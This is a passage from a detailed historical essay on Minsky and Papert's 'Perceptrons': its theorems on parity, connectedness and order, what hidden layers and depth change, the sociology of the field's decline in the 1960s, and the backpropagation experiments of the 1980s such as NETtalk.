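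Accounts of the book differ over the rate. Liu gives the cube-root bound, but Minsky and Papert had already raised it to the square root in a note added to the 1967 paper. The mathematician Jan Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, described this stronger version as one of the book's main results. Under it, the order of connectedness on an n × n grid is at least some constant times n. Nobody had settled whether the order was a constant times n², the total number of points. For figures in three dimensions it is proportional to the total, and Minsky and Papert obtained a similar result for a grid whose opposite edges join up. They reported that on a 100 × 100 grid of that kind, some detectors must each look at many hundreds of points.

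A related theorem, which Mycielski credits to Michael Paterson, describes exactly what low-order perceptrons can do with such properties. They can compute the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. To do this, they add up the black squares, subtract the pairs of neighbouring black squares, and add the black two-by-two blocks, so the largest detector looks at four points. But a low-order perceptron that responds only to a figure's topology, meaning what survives stretching and bending, can use only that number. It gives the same answer for a solid disc as for a ring with a separate dot beside it, since both come to 1.

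### Two easy properties that are hard together

Minsky and Papert proved that a somewhat larger perceptron may not be able to test for two properties at once, even if perceptrons can test for each one separately. Each property may need only units that look at a single point of the image, while testing for both can require units that look at more and more points as the image grows, without limit.

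Minsky and Papert divided the points of the image into three equal groups, A, B and C. "More active points in A than in C" has order 1, because it can be tested by giving every point in A a weight of +1 and every point in C a weight of −1. "More active points in B than in C" has order 1 for the same reason. But the order of the condition that both are true grows without limit as the groups get larger.

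Averaging within each group turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial in the three counts. If some fixed order were enough for groups of every size, a limiting argument would produce a single nonzero polynomial f(α, β), where α is A's lead over C and β is B's lead over C. This polynomial would have to be at least zero when both leads are positive and at most zero otherwise. When α is large, the term with the highest power of α, written αᴺg(β), outweighs all the others.

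- If N is even, pick a positive β for which g(β) isn't zero. For large positive α both leads are positive, so g(β) must be positive. But αᴺ is also positive for large negative α, and f is then positive where it shouldn't be.
- If N is odd, pick a negative β for which g(β) isn't zero. For large positive α the polynomial can't be positive, so g(β) must be negative. For large negative α, αᴺ is negative too, and f again comes out positive where it shouldn't.

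The region where both leads are positive has a corner, and no polynomial can change sign along just that boundary.

The book claimed slightly more than it proved. Its argument gave one pair of properties that was hard to combine with AND and another that was hard to combine with OR, but didn't guarantee that any single pair was hard to combine both ways. Bruce and Easdown (1992) noticed this gap in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*. They repaired the proof with simpler properties, of the form "more than half the points in this group are active", and extended it to any number of groups.

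Minsky and Papert proved that the order grows with the number of inputs, but not how fast. By 2009 the best lower bound for two threshold units joined by AND was about the square root of the number of inputs. *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (2009) raised it to a constant times the number of inputs, which is as fast as any order can grow. This limit on perceptrons is therefore more severe than Minsky and Papert had shown.

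### What a second layer does to the limits

All of these results depend on restrictions on which points of the image each detector can receive. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert also considered a type of machine without these restrictions, which A. Gamba had built in Italy. Each of its detectors was a threshold unit that could receive every point of the image, so the machine was a network with one hidden layer. They showed that it computes parity easily.

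The hidden layer has n units. The first fires when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives them alternating weights of +1 and −1, starting with +1, and fires when the total reaches 1. With three inputs, the network works like this:

| Active inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
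| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every weight is 1 or −1. For 400 inputs, the network has 400 hidden units and 160,400 weights, whereas a perceptron made of masks would have needed 2⁴⁰⁰ detectors. The theorem about order still holds, since every hidden unit receives all the inputs, but it is no longer an obstacle. Two hidden units and an output unit that requires both to fire also solve the A, B and C problem.

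The most famous limits of perceptrons did not apply to networks with a hidden layer, and Minsky and Papert had said so in print two years before the book. But they were "quite certain" that a hidden layer would not bring the deeper geometric properties within reach. They conjectured that a Gamba machine for connectedness would need nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves that can be drawn on the grid, a number that grows exponentially with the grid's size. They did expect such machines to read printed characters well.

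They said openly that they had no proof. The number of points a unit takes input from means little when every hidden unit may take input from all of them, so a theorem would have to limit the number of units instead. They had also found no way to apply the averaging trick, their main tool, to weights inside the hidden layer.

In the book's closing chapter, in a passage Liu quotes at length, Minsky and Papert wrote that the perceptron's virtues, such as its linearity and its learning theorem, had no obvious counterpart in machines with many layers. In the book's best-known sentence, they called it an important research problem to explain or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". This judgment was not a mathematical finding, whatever influence it had on the field. No theorem in the book shows that a hidden layer can't learn useful detectors, and the book analyses only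 learning that leaves all the detectors fixed.

The passage does include one true statement about deeper networks: if there are no loops and each unit takes input from a limited number of units in the layer below, the network can compute only properties of finite order. This assumes a fixed number of layers. If each unit takes input from two others, a unit in the tenth layer can depend on 1,024 inputs. Ten rounds of XOR can compute the parity of 1,024 inputs by combining the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Each XOR needs three threshold units (an OR, an AND, and one that subtracts the AND from the OR), so the network has 3,069 units in 20 layers. All its weights are 1 or −1, and no unit has more than two inputs. Making a network larger by adding layers therefore gets around a limit that adding detectors to a single layer cannot.

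Rosenblatt's colleague David Block praised the book's "mathematical virtuosity" in a 1970 review, which the blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) quotes. But he called the title "seriously misleading to the naive reader", because Minsky and Papert used the word for only some of the machines that Rosenblatt had called perceptrons. This is fair as a point about names, since Rosenblatt had also studied networks with feedback and with adaptable middle layers, which the theorems did not cover. However, the theorems covered most of the machines that Rosenblatt's group and others had built.

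Mycielski agreed that the theorems ended the hope of a universal pattern recogniser based on the perceptron learning rule. He disagreed with Minsky and Papert's broader view that people should analyse intelligent tasks one by one instead of looking for a single simple principle. He pointed out that physics has laws that rule out perpetual motion machines, but nobody had found a law that ruled out a large machine with a short description being as intelligent as a person. His reply was fair, because the theorems proved limits for only one family of large machines, and Minsky and Papert's doubts about the others rested on judgment.

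The limits on order still apply to any machine that combines fixed detectors of restricted scope in a single learned layer. A perceptron built today with a billion small random detectors still couldn't compute parity or reliably tell connected figures from disconnected ones. Minsky and Papert were not against learning machines, and they thought a perceptron could do well if its detectors were chosen to suit the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program. That leaves open whether a person or a machine should choose the detectors.

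### Can a network find the parity solution by itself?

Someone who knew the answer designed the hidden units in the parity network above. To study networks that must discover such units themselves, theorists usually use sparse parity, in which the right answer is the parity of only k of the n inputs. The learner sees examples but isn't told which k inputs matter.

This is hard for gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error, because finding only some of the inputs that matter does not reduce the error. Suppose that three inputs matter and a network outputs the parity of two of them. Over all possible images it is right exactly half the time, no better than a network that computes the parity of three wrong inputs or one that guesses at random. The error therefore gives little guidance on which inputs to try next. With 50 inputs there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and about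 126 trillion possible sets of 25.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the resulting limit. If the data contain a constant level of noise, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. The bound applies to any architecture, so adding units or layers will not remove it. In this respect, a worry from 1969 still holds in a much more general form, for networks that Minsky and Papert had no means of analysing.

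But the same paper reports that, in a wide variety of experiments, ordinary networks do learn sparse parities in a number of steps close to this limit. They identify the inputs that matter without any built-in preference for solutions that use few inputs. This is a counterexample to the idea that a hidden layer can't learn useful detectors for a problem of this kind. In one of the cases studied, the network learns only if its layers are trained together rather than one after another.

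During this training, the error hardly changes for a long time, and then the network solves the problem. Other measurements show that the network makes steady progress while the error is flat, which is where the paper gets its title. An observer who stopped the experiment during the flat stretch would have wrongly concluded that the network was making no progress and that more computing time would be a waste.

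The benefit of more computing time depends on k. If the number of steps grew exactly as n to the power k, doubling the number of inputs would multiply the work by 8 when three inputs matter and by about 1,000 when ten do. Larger computers therefore let gradient descent handle larger problems when k is small but make almost no difference when k is large. Changing the method can help far more. Without noise, each example is a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0, and ordinary elimination can usually find the right set of inputs from somewhat more than n random examples, for any k. On this one problem, the critics were clearly right to prefer ideas to machinery, but the theorems don't show whether recognising speech or objects resembles parity.

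### Working in steps

Minsky and Papert argued that perceptrons failed on parity and connectedness because both are naturally serial. A machine can find the parity of a row of inputs by going along it and switching between "even" and "odd" at every active input. It has to remember only its place in the row and which of the two currently applies. For connectedness, their 1967 paper gave a procedure that scans the figure and traces its boundaries while storing only two positions at a time, which takes 18 bits on a grid of 400 points. The perceptron had trouble because it had to examine everything at once and combine the results in a single vote. Rosenblatt had said much the same about adding up a million digits.

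Extra layers can supply the missing steps. To test connectedness, a network can first find which pairs of black squares are neighbours. Two squares are within two steps of each other if they have a common neighbour, within four steps if some square is within two steps of both, and so on. Each round doubles the distance covered and takes a layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs. On a 20 × 20 grid nine rounds are enough, because no path needs more than 399 steps. The network has about 580 million threshold units in some 20 layers, and none of its weights is large.

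That was far too large for a machine in 1969, and it is still wasteful, since a short program does the same job with 18 binary digits. But the number of units per round grows only as the cube of the number of squares. If Minsky and Papert's conjecture about a single hidden layer is right, a few extra layers replace an exponential number of units with a manageable one. Their 1988 edition, which applied the old lessons to a new generation of networks, appeared when networks that deep were still uncommon.

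The language models of the 2020s have another way to take steps. They are built from transformers, networks that produce text one piece at a time and can read back what they have produced. A transformer that writes down the running parity after each input only has to combine the last result with the next input. Learning also becomes easier if the training text includes these running results, because each one shows whether the latest input changed the parity. The network no longer has to search through all the sets of inputs that might matter. Learning sparse parity by gradient descent remains difficult for a network trained only on the inputs and the final answer.

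## What the participants said later, and why the field shrank

When *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had already stopped. Most of the explanations come from interviews the participants gave much later, when they knew the outcome and had reputations to protect. Minsky's remark about bigger machines comes from one of those interviews.

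### Minsky's memory of 1965

Minsky made the remark at MIT on 25 October 1989 to Mikel Olazaran, a doctoral student from Edinburgh writing a thesis on the history of neural networks. According to Olazaran, Minsky said there had been perhaps thousands of projects in the early 1960s, including a good one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built Minos, but nothing happened because the machines were very limited. Minsky said that by 1965 people were getting worried and wanted money for bigger machines, "but they didn't seem to be going anywhere". He said this was when he and Papert tried to work out what such machines could do.

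This is an opponent's recollection of events 24 years earlier, and some of the details are doubtful. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert had estimated that there were perhaps a hundred groups. Olazaran dates the start of their project to about 1963, when Papert arrived at MIT, so it can't have been a response to requests made in 1965. Minsky also didn't name anyone who had asked for a bigger machine. The only project he mentioned was SRI's, and SRI didn't ask for a larger machine in its 1965 proposal to the Air Force.

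Still, the remark has support from Marshall Yovits, who had been in charge of Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and in 1989 was still angry at the way people at MIT had disparaged the work. He told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had never got "the big dollars" for the machinery he thought he had to build. Like Minsky, though, Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless anyway. Richard O'Brien, who had headed biological sciences at Cornell, also wrote in a letter that Rosenblatt had wanted "a massive expansion of fabricated perceptrons".

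O'Brien's letter also suggests that such memories can be unreliable. He remembered Tobermory as a machine that would see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak, and say that it must be a mouse. But the design the Cornell group described in 1963 was for sound only. Either the group expanded its plans or the story became exaggerated.

Minsky himself had once hoped that a large enough network might be all it took. In 1951 he built a network later known as SNARC, which simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. It had 40 artificial neurons and nearly 300 vacuum tubes, wired at random. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints what Minsky told Jeremy Bernstein of *The New Yorker* about it in 1981. He said that something in the machine was usually wrong, but it kept working anyway. He had the "naive idea" that a big enough network with enough memory loops might get lucky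 and start to picture things in its head. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford to build.

The cost is easy to believe. SNARC needed about seven tubes per neuron, so a thousand neurons would have taken about 7,000 tubes and a million would have taken seven million. Minsky recalled that even a radio with 20 tubes often broke down. But the cost of a larger experiment isn't evidence of how it would have turned out. By his own account, Minsky gave up on large random networks without finding out which of his two explanations was correct, and nothing he reported about SNARC suggests that a larger one would have done what he hoped.

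Charles Rosen, who led the neural network work at SRI, thought Minsky was upset to see Rosenblatt, an upstart, getting famous in a field that Minsky had abandoned after little success. Rosenblatt and Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences drew spectators. But Rosen was guessing at a rival's motives, and he believed that Minsky had done the SRI project a lot of harm.

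Minsky's account of the effect of *Perceptrons* changed as neural networks became popular again. In 1981, when they were still out of fashion, he told Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He said the trouble was that the book was too good and left nothing for students to do. In 1989, he told Olazaran that the perceptron project had been "really dead" by the mid-1960s, several years before the book. Papert had complained in 1988 that people in AI had "appropriated" his and Minsky's work as a proof that neural networks were universally bad.

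Minsky, however, hadn't changed his mind. In *The problem with perceptrons*, a video recorded in January 2011, he said that a network without loops can't learn to count the objects in a picture, and that his colleagues believed otherwise because of a "false rumor". Extra layers can replace the loops for pictures of a fixed size, but Minsky's claim was about learning, and this doesn't settle whether a network could learn the right weights.

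### How a scientific argument ends

Olazaran did most of his interviews in the United States in the autumn of 1989, some by telephone. He talked to Minsky, Papert, Widrow, several SRI engineers and two ONR officials who had dealt with Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971. David Block, who had defended him in print, was also dead. So the two people who had argued the Cornell case most publicly never got to answer Minsky's later versions of events.

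Olazaran's theory came from the sociologists Harry Collins and Bruno Latour. They held that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, because a determined researcher can always question how an experiment was done or whether it matters. Collins studied the 1970s dispute over whether the physicist Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. When Weber accepted a particular method of calibrating the detectors, he gave up objections he could plausibly have kept making. On this view, an argument ends when one side can no longer find the money, colleagues and equipment to continue it. The winners' interpretation then becomes the basis for further research, and people eventually find it hard to see how anyone could have thought otherwise.

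Block offered another interpretation of *Perceptrons* in his 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or easily tell which of the two spirals on the book's cover is in one piece. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so Block argued that a machine with the same weaknesses shouldn't worry him. Block saw the simple perceptron as a temporary step toward networks with more layers and feedback. He admitted that no existing perceptron could "even begin to compete with a mouse".

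This reply is good if the aim is to model what people see at a glance, but much weaker if the aim is to build a machine that can solve problems, because a person who can't see the answer can still count the dots or trace the line with a finger. Olazaran noticed that the brain was a convenient argument for connectionists, who could say that people failed too when a machine failed, but didn't much care whether brains worked the same way when it succeeded.

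Widrow raised a different objection, telling Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything, and that his own group's networks were already far more sophisticated. His point about the definition is fair, but his objection is a poor defence of the research, because those networks weren't working well enough for him to stay in the field, and he had largely left it by the time the book appeared.

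By 1969 the critics had few active opponents left. Olazaran calls *Perceptrons* the "last push" and argues that many of its arguments had been circulating for years in talks and debates. In his account, the book didn't cause the decline. It went unanswered because Widrow and the SRI engineers had moved on to other work and Rosenblatt couldn't raise enough money or support to respond. Readers then took its proofs about a single layer of learned weights to apply to neural networks in general.

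Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, also argued that this reading of the book succeeded because symbolic AI was growing as an institution and needed to justify itself. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) uses his and the sociologist Trevor Pinch's terms, "official-history mode" and "research-area mode", for the two ways of telling the story. In the official history the proofs settled the matter, but the researchers themselves had found plenty to argue about.

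The dates fit Olazaran's account of the book very well, but he also makes a much stronger theoretical claim, that the winning side's technical superiority results from a controversy's ending and therefore can't be the cause. This principle rules out in advance the reason his own interviewees gave most often, that they had tried and failed to train networks with more than one layer. The parity theorem also isn't open to negotiation as he suggests, because Block could dispute its importance but not its truth. One can accept Olazaran's chronology, the most valuable part of the thesis, without accepting the principle.

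### The layer nobody could train

Widrow's group at Stanford University worked with a threshold unit called the Adaline and with networks of Adalines called Madalines. Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, known as least mean squares (LMS), trained a single layer. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for training two layers. When the output was wrong, the procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible to correct it, selecting those that were easiest to change. If no combination of first-layer changes worked, it adjusted the second layer. Widrow reported success on a network with three units in the first layer and one in the second, and he was testing larger networks.

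In 1989 Widrow remembered the work as a failure. He could train the first layer if the second was fixed, because he knew what the second layer did with its inputs and could work out how to change the first. He had no general rule for training both layers at once. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," he told Olazaran, and he thought this was why he had stopped working on neural networks. The two accounts are compatible, because a procedure that seems to work on four units is not a general method, and Widrow had never claimed that this one was guaranteed to work.

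Widrow also had a better use for the LMS rule. If he removed the threshold from a single Adaline and connected it to an antenna, the rule could train it to make the antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. This worked reliably, and he could prove mathematically that it would. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky and his colleagues used adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines, which let the same line carry about four times as much data. Engineers later used the LMS rule to cancel echoes as well, and by 1989 even the cheapest modems contained what Widrow called effectively one neuron.

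So some of the decline was a change of label. A piece of early neural network research became standard telephone equipment, but its users thought of it as signal processing. People who said that nothing had come of the 1960s work were not counting it. But its commercial success also supports the critics' view of larger networks, because it came from a single unit.

Widrow dated the change of direction to about 1965 or 1966, when he remembered Hoff leaving to join Intel, but Intel wasn't founded until 1968. The exact year he gave isn't reliable, though the change must have begun by 1967, when his group published on adaptive antennas.

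SRI's neural network project ended at about the same time. Its funding ran out in 1966, and Rosen recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". His colleague Nils Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could. Both men told Olazaran that they had never found a way to train more than one layer automatically. Rosen called this the most critical problem and said everybody knew about it.

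The explanation the participants gave in 1989, that nobody had known how to train all the layers of a machine, already appears in documents from the 1960s. In a 1961 survey, published in the same journal volume as Minsky's critique, J. K. Hawkins wrote that intermediate layers could compute functions such as XOR but that nobody had found a general way to teach them. Rosenblatt included the problem in his list of unsolved problems in 1962. In a 1965 book on learning machines, Nilsson wrote that there were still no efficient rules for training every layer.

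The critics were right that the field lacked an idea it badly needed. But several groups knew exactly which idea was missing and had been looking for it for years, so it's unfair to suggest that connectionists hadn't noticed, or that they all expected bigger machines to make up for it.

### A robot for the Pentagon

The SRI engineers then took up symbolic AI. Rosen got together a group of 15 to 25 people, who met once or twice a week for three or four months to choose a project that would get them into mainstream AI. They decided on a mobile robot, later named Shakey. To help build it they hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Some of them had also been impressed by Larry Roberts's program at MIT, which turned photographs of simple blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of the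 blocks' geometry.

Rosen said it took him up to two years to sell the robot, Shakey, to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Some of the people he had to convince didn't like perceptrons and knew that his group had been working on them. ARPA then paid for six or seven years of work. Shakey could find its way around a room full of large blocks and take a block from one room to another. It used a model of its surroundings to plan what to do, and a television camera to check whether the plan was working.

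The same people at the same institute had run out of money for neural networks, then got years of support from the richest sponsor in the field for a symbolic robot. The engineers themselves had come to think that they could do more with symbolic programs, so this doesn't show that ARPA chose badly. Nilsson said that learning LISP had started to be more interesting than neural networks. Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, said that by the late 1960s the neural approach had "intellectually run out of esteem".

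Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had quite a lot of influence on the group's decision. Richard Duda, another of the engineers, said Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and was familiar with Minos. That gave Minsky the opportunity to influence them, but none of the SRI people Olazaran quotes says that Minsky talked them into it.

Rosen recalled that when the neural network project at SRI stopped, computers had become available and simulations were possible. His group could have run larger neural networks than before, but it chose to use its new machines for something else.

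### Rosenblatt's money

Rosenblatt never gave up on perceptrons. He kept working on Tobermory, but he couldn't find anyone to pay for perceptrons on the scale he wanted. He also studied whether memories could be transferred between rats and how to detect planets around other stars from measurements of light.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, gave Olazaran rough figures for the 1960s. ONR could provide $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money from ARPA, and the National Science Foundation didn't help either. Denicoff explained that Rosenblatt did traditional science and wasn't offering a large practical payoff. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's book came out.

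O'Brien gave a different account at a memorial for Rosenblatt in July 1971. He said that Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants only a few years earlier, and that he was a victim of the Mansfield Amendment, a condition on the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited military funding to research with a direct military use. The money had "melted like summer snow", O'Brien said, and very little was left in the last few months.

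O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's. He spoke of several agencies and may have been including the work on rats, or he may just have been generous to a dead colleague. The amendment could explain why money disappeared around 1970, but it came too late to explain what happened at Stanford and SRI, or Rosenblatt's failure to get a large grant in the mid-1960s.

Federal research budgets had been growing more slowly since about 1965, and sponsors had started to ask for practical results. This probably hurt Rosenblatt, but symbolic AI expanded in the same years with money from the same Defense Department, so these pressures can't fully explain why neural network research shrank. ARPA's choice to fund the symbolic groups mattered more, as did the fact that ONR's budget was too small to make up the difference.

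Yovits said that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War. ONR found a way to work with him anyway. It is unclear whether the lack of a clearance hurt him at ARPA, which had far more money to give.

### Did the campaign against perceptrons work?

Minsky and Papert wanted to affect funding. Papert admitted in 1988 that there was "some hostility in the energy behind" their research. Part of their drive, he wrote, came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put connectionist methods to practical use. His essay *One AI or Many?* turns the rivalry into a fairy tale about two sisters, one artificial and one natural. A new monarch called Lord DARPA, after ARPA's later name, has the largest coffers in the kingdom of the sciences. The artificial sister wants his money for herself, so the natural sister,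 who builds neural networks, has to die.

The researchers who were criticised remembered it without the humour. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Stephen Grossberg, who developed his own neural network theories as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility". He said everyone who managed to work on networks in the 1960s and 1970s could confirm that the two men's opposition had a dampening effect.

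This is good evidence of what Minsky and Papert intended and of how it felt to their opponents, but there is much less evidence that Minsky and Papert's opposition changed a funding decision. Neither Yovits nor Denicoff gives it as the reason Rosenblatt couldn't get a big grant. Yovits said that investigators began to lose interest because Rosenblatt's device worked in a simple way but didn't seem to have a future. The closest thing to direct evidence is Rosen's memory of having to win over people who disliked perceptrons before ARPA would pay for a robot. Those people may have got their opinion from Minsky or formed it by looking at what perceptrons had done.

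Grossberg's complaint also concerns a different period. The campaign can't have driven out researchers who left because they were stuck, but it could have discouraged their replacements. A young researcher in 1970 would have found very little money, hardly any senior people to work for, and a famous book that called the extension to many layers probably sterile. In the United States only a few people carried on, most of them far from the main AI laboratories, while related brain research stayed relatively strong in Europe. Olazaran reports that some researchers worked on backpropagation before 1986 and met considerable resistance within AI. If so, the hostility may have done more damage after the field had shrunk than before.

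### Promises and weak computers

Many symbolic researchers blamed Rosenblatt's publicity. One scientist, quoted anonymously in Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, called him "a press agent's dream". Yovits thought the criticism unfair. He said that ONR was a public agency that had to show people what it was doing, and that it had welcomed the attention.

Exaggeration can't explain why neural networks lost out to symbolic AI, because symbolic researchers made equally large promises. According to Technology Stories, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that Simon and Newell's predictions were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to alert the world to developments they judged to be only a decade away. Their promises helped win over ARPA.

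The press coverage could be just as wild. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article about Shakey which reported that Minsky had predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Rosen thought much of the article was rubbish but was pleased with the notoriety. Rosenblatt believed that the big promises of 1958 had lost him the respect of other scientists, and he may well have been right, but a sponsor who disliked big promises would have had trouble funding any kind of AI.

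The weakness of computers is a more serious explanation. Yovits said that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period", before engineers could put very large numbers of components on a chip. Olazaran adds that Minos, the Mark I and the Madaline stored their weights in analogue hardware, which was losing ground by about 1965, while the digital computers used for symbolic AI were improving quickly. Symbolic researchers therefore got better computers every few years without having to build them.

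But Widrow needed a rule for training his second layer, and a faster computer wouldn't have given him one. He had the same problem even in networks small enough to build by hand. Cheaper computers might have helped indirectly by letting more people try more rules, and they would have made a real difference to Rosenblatt's plans for speech. Still, the lack of computing power is a much less convincing explanation of why Stanford and SRI gave up than the one their members gave.

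The lack of a training method best explains why these researchers left. It doesn't explain why so few others came to look for one, since an unsolved problem can also attract people to a field. The distribution of money seems to be the main reason for that. The field had few results to show sponsors because it lacked a method, and few people could afford to spend years looking for one without a sponsor.

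Denicoff doubted that more money would have solved the problem. His rule of thumb was that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its eventual progress within a few years, and that further progress is slow and difficult. He told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who said they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". His rule may describe how most research programmes end, but it doesn't distinguish a field with little progress left to make from one that lacks a single method, and in 1966 nobody at ONR could tell which kind neural networks were.

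## The experiments of the 1980s and the same objection again

The training method that Widrow's and Rosen's groups had lacked appeared in September 1985, in a technical report from the University of California, San Diego. The Office of Naval Research, which had sponsored Rosenblatt, helped fund the work. In the report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) derived backpropagation and tested it on small problems, several of which Minsky and Papert had discussed in their book. Rumelhart and his colleagues noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently worked out similar rules.

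Rumelhart and his co-authors agreed with Minsky and Papert that no rule for hidden units was as dependable as the perceptron rule for a single layer. They relied on simulations to argue that backpropagation worked.

### Small networks that found their own detectors

The XOR network had two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit, with the inputs also connected directly to the output. The hidden and output units each had a bias, which is a threshold with its sign reversed. With the five connection weights, that made seven numbers to learn. Training started from small random values because hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical corrections and stay identical. The network solved the problem after 558 passes through the four input patterns. Its hidden unit turned on when both inputs were off, and then turned the output off.

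Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units to compute the parity of four inputs, which took 2,825 passes through the 16 patterns. The hidden units learned to count the inputs that were off. Minsky and Papert had designed the same network by hand in 1967, except that theirs counted the inputs that were on. The San Diego group hadn't thought of this solution before backpropagation found it.

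Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short paper in *Nature*, described a network with only two hidden units that detected whether the right half of a row of six inputs mirrored the left. After training, each hidden unit had equal and opposite weights at mirror positions, so a symmetric pattern added up to zero. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns had a different sum, and only its mirror image could cancel it. The two hidden units had the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetric pattern turned on one of them.

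| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Numbers to learn | Training passes | Patterns shown in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 7 | 558 | 2,232 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 25 | 2,825 | 45,200 |
| Symmetry | 6 | 2 | 17 | 1,425 | 91,200 |
| Family trees | 36 | 30 | 630 | 1,500 | 150,000 |

In the first three tasks the network saw every possible input during training, so its success shows that it could find a solution but not that it could generalise. The family-tree task tested generalisation on a small scale. The network learned facts such as who Colin's aunts were only as triples of a person, a relationship and another person, taken from an English family and an Italian one with the same structure. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 triples, and it got the other four right. Four test cases are very few, but the network had also learned detectors that nobody had put in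 by hand. One hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of this information was in the input, since every person had a separate input unit.

The 1985 report also included a task that bears on one of Rosenblatt's worst problems, that his perceptrons failed to recognise a shape in a part of the image where they hadn't been trained on it. Rumelhart and colleagues wanted a network to tell a T from a C in any position and in four orientations. Each hidden unit looked at a three-by-three patch of the image, and they made all these units share the same nine weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. The network needed between 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns to learn the task. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in 1980. Sharing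 weights was an idea about wiring, and it reduced the number of weights the network had to learn.

### NETtalk reads aloud

A year later, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that performed a task people outside the field could appreciate. It turned spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, which a commercial synthesiser then spoke.

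NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units representing features such as voicing and tongue position. The network had 18,629 weights, counting a threshold for every unit.

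Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained their network, NETtalk, on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. Early on it gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it babbled. After ten passes through the words a listener could understand it, and after 50 it got 95 per cent of the phonemes right. On 439 further words from the same child, without more training, it scored 78 per cent.

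They also used a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, starting with the 1,000 commonest, which tend to have the most irregular spellings.

| Network and test | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|
| No hidden units, 1,000 common words | 82% |
| 120 hidden units, 1,000 common words | 98% |
| The same network, whole dictionary, no further training | 77% |
| After one training pass through the dictionary | 85% |
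| After five passes | 90% |

These percentages are for single sounds. If errors fell at random, a network that got 90 per cent of sounds right would pronounce only about 53 per cent of six-letter words without a mistake. Widrow could have reached the 82 per cent achieved by the network with no hidden units, because the 1960s groups knew how to train a single layer of learned weights. Hidden units, which needed backpropagation, cut the errors on common words from 18 per cent to 2.

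### Minsky and Papert's reply

In 1988 Minsky and Papert published a new edition of *Perceptrons* with a prologue and an epilogue about the revival. In the prologue they said that little of significance had happened in the field since 1969. This was the "no new ideas" part of the charge, made after backpropagation had already been published. The epilogue gives their technical reasons, which are better than that remark suggests.

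They pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate slopes. The network uses those slopes for gradient descent, which gets stuck wherever every small change makes the error worse, even if a much better solution exists further away.

In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues had seen the network get stuck only twice, both times in a version with two hidden units. The exception was adding two-digit binary numbers, where about half the runs got stuck because the network had used the wrong hidden unit for the low-order digits and couldn't carry. When they gave it one more hidden unit than it needed, it always succeeded. In the *Nature* paper they explained that extra connections add dimensions to the space of possible weights, and these provide paths around a barrier. Stafford had recommended spare units in 1963 for much the same reason. Making a network slightly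 larger had now cured a failure of learning, though only in networks with a handful of inputs.

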